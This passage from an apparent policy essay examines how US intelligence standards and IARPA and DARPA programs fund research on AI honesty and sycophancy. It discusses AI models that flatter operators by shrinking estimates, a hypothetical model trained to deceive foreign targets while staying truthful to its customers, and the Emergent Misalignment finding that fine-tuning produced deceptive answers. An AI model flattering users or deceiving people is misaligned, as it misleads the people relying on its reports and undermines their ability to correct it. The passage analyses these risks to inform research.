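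The few who have made that argument explicitly include the MAST team, the Air Force's intelligence staff, and McMahon, who proposed amending the directive. ICD 505 is the strongest official link between ICD 203 and AI, but it governs how agencies use the technology and does not fund research.

The larger funders give other reasons. In its BENGAL material, IARPA says it wants systems that preserve attribution to original sources and avoid errors, which echoes the standards without citing them. IARPA uses the Curveball case to justify REASON. DARPA talks about missions, operators and life-or-death decisions. *Digital Yes-Men*, a paper on sycophantic military AI, also argues on operational grounds that sycophancy strengthens users' existing biases in the short term and leads organizations to trust the systems too much in the long term.

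The standards have given honesty research some legitimacy, mostly among people who already work with intelligence. Military need has probably done more. A researcher looking for support could reasonably cite ICD 203 for what a good assessment contains and the military argument for why a bad one is dangerous.

Some alignment researchers want the recognition. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish, and its introduction calls the program "a crucial step to ensure alignment research gets deployed into government". DARPA also tells AI developers on its *AI Forge* page that taking part will "expand national security credibility". A company could earn that credibility by attending a forum without making its models more honest, so buyers should ask for test results instead.

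### Secrecy, narrow fixes and obedience

There is little reason to worry that results from the programs above will be classified, though that is the usual concern about intelligence funding. IARPA ruled out approaches that needed classified data, and AI Forge expects permissive open-source licenses. Secrecy does more damage after the research ends, when an agency uses the tools on real assessments and learns which models slant them and how often. Those findings would be the most valuable to other researchers, but the agency has a decent reason to withhold them, because a list of ways to bias its analysis would also help its adversaries. It could still tell the developer privately and publish error rates without the examples.

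The rules also exclude many people who do honesty research. Only US universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, each may submit one proposal per round, and the lead researchers must be citizens or permanent residents. Independent research groups can join only as partners, with approval.

Narrow fixes are a more serious limit. Replacing human names in a transcript may make a model agree less often without making it more honest. Such a fix can be worth buying even if researchers learn little from it. IARPA did require methods that generalize across models and versions, which should favor more basic findings. To see whether a fix generalizes across tasks, researchers could train a model to stop flattering intelligence customers, then test whether it flatters patients or investors. If it does, the training reduced flattery in one setting without making the model honest more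 generally.

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and it wants evidence that a model adheres to what its operator intends. This is sensible in most military uses, such as controlling a vehicle, but in analysis it can reward a model for telling users what they want to hear. The user in the hospital experiment intended "to show" that prices hadn't risen, so a model that shrank its estimate was following that intent.

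An agency can resolve this by letting the operator decide what the model works on, which files it may open and when it stops, but not what it concludes from the evidence. Parts of the AI Forge agenda fit this division, such as the call for models that notice the limits of their competence and seek human guidance, which an analyst would call admitting uncertainty. But a contractor who scores a model only on whether operators got what they wanted will train it to flatter them.

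### Honesty toward the customer or toward everyone

ICD 203 covers what analysts tell their customers but not what their service tells foreign targets. A case officer may lie about their own employer when talking to a diplomat, then write a truthful report of the conversation. An agency might want a model that can also deceive targets while reporting truthfully to the agency, and funding honesty research might produce one.

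Many alignment researchers and some developers want more than this. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should be honest with practically everyone and avoid even white lies. This standard applies to sincere assertions, so fiction, role-play set up by a user and one-sided essays written on request don't count as lies.

The two standards overlap more than they appear to. If an officer asks a model to draft a cover story, the model deceives nobody in that conversation, because the officer knows the story is false. The draft may be harmful, but that is a separate objection. The standards differ when the model itself talks to the diplomat under a false name, which it can do if it must be honest only toward its customer but not if it must be honest toward everyone.

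The case for the limited version is that people already practice it. Analysts have relied for decades on colleagues whose job is to deceive others. An intelligence service that couldn't use a model in its operations would also buy a different one. The limited version may still address much of what alignment researchers fear most, a system that deceives the people responsible for correcting it. If a model always tells those people the truth, they can find out what it has said to everyone else.

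A rule that lets a model deceive targets but not customers depends on the model knowing who the customers are. An analyst, an inspector general, a congressional committee and an allied service may all read the same assessment, and an agency's leaders may not regard all of them as customers. An official who wants to mislead Congress would only have to describe the committee as an outside audience. Impostors could also fool the model. Suppose a model holds 2,000 conversations a month with customers and mistakes the customer for a target in one of every hundred. It would then be free to deceive customers in 20 conversations a month, and the customers couldn't tell which.

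Training a model to deceive may also affect more than the intended targets. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. When the training examples instead showed users asking for insecure code for a class on security, the effect disappeared. This suggests that training a model to deceive when openly asked is safer than training it to deceive the person asking, which is mildly encouraging for the limited standard. But the experiment involved code and an older model, so it doesn't show that months of practice at fooling diplomats would be as harmless.

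False stories that an intelligence service plants abroad can also end up in its own reporting. If newspapers repeat one, an AI analyst that searches the open press may find it and honestly report it to the customer as evidence. Only someone who knew about the operation could correct the error, and secrecy rules may keep that person away from the analyst.

Honesty toward everyone is easier to check, since any sincere statement that contradicts the model's belief is a failure. If the model is allowed to deceive some people, a tester must also establish whom it believed it was addressing and whether it was allowed to deceive them. Requiring honesty toward everyone hardly limits an agency's analytic work, because analysts have no need to lie to anyone. An agency that insists on using AI for deception could use a separate model, keep that model's training out of the one its analysts use, and repeat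 the same honesty tests on the analysts' model after every update.
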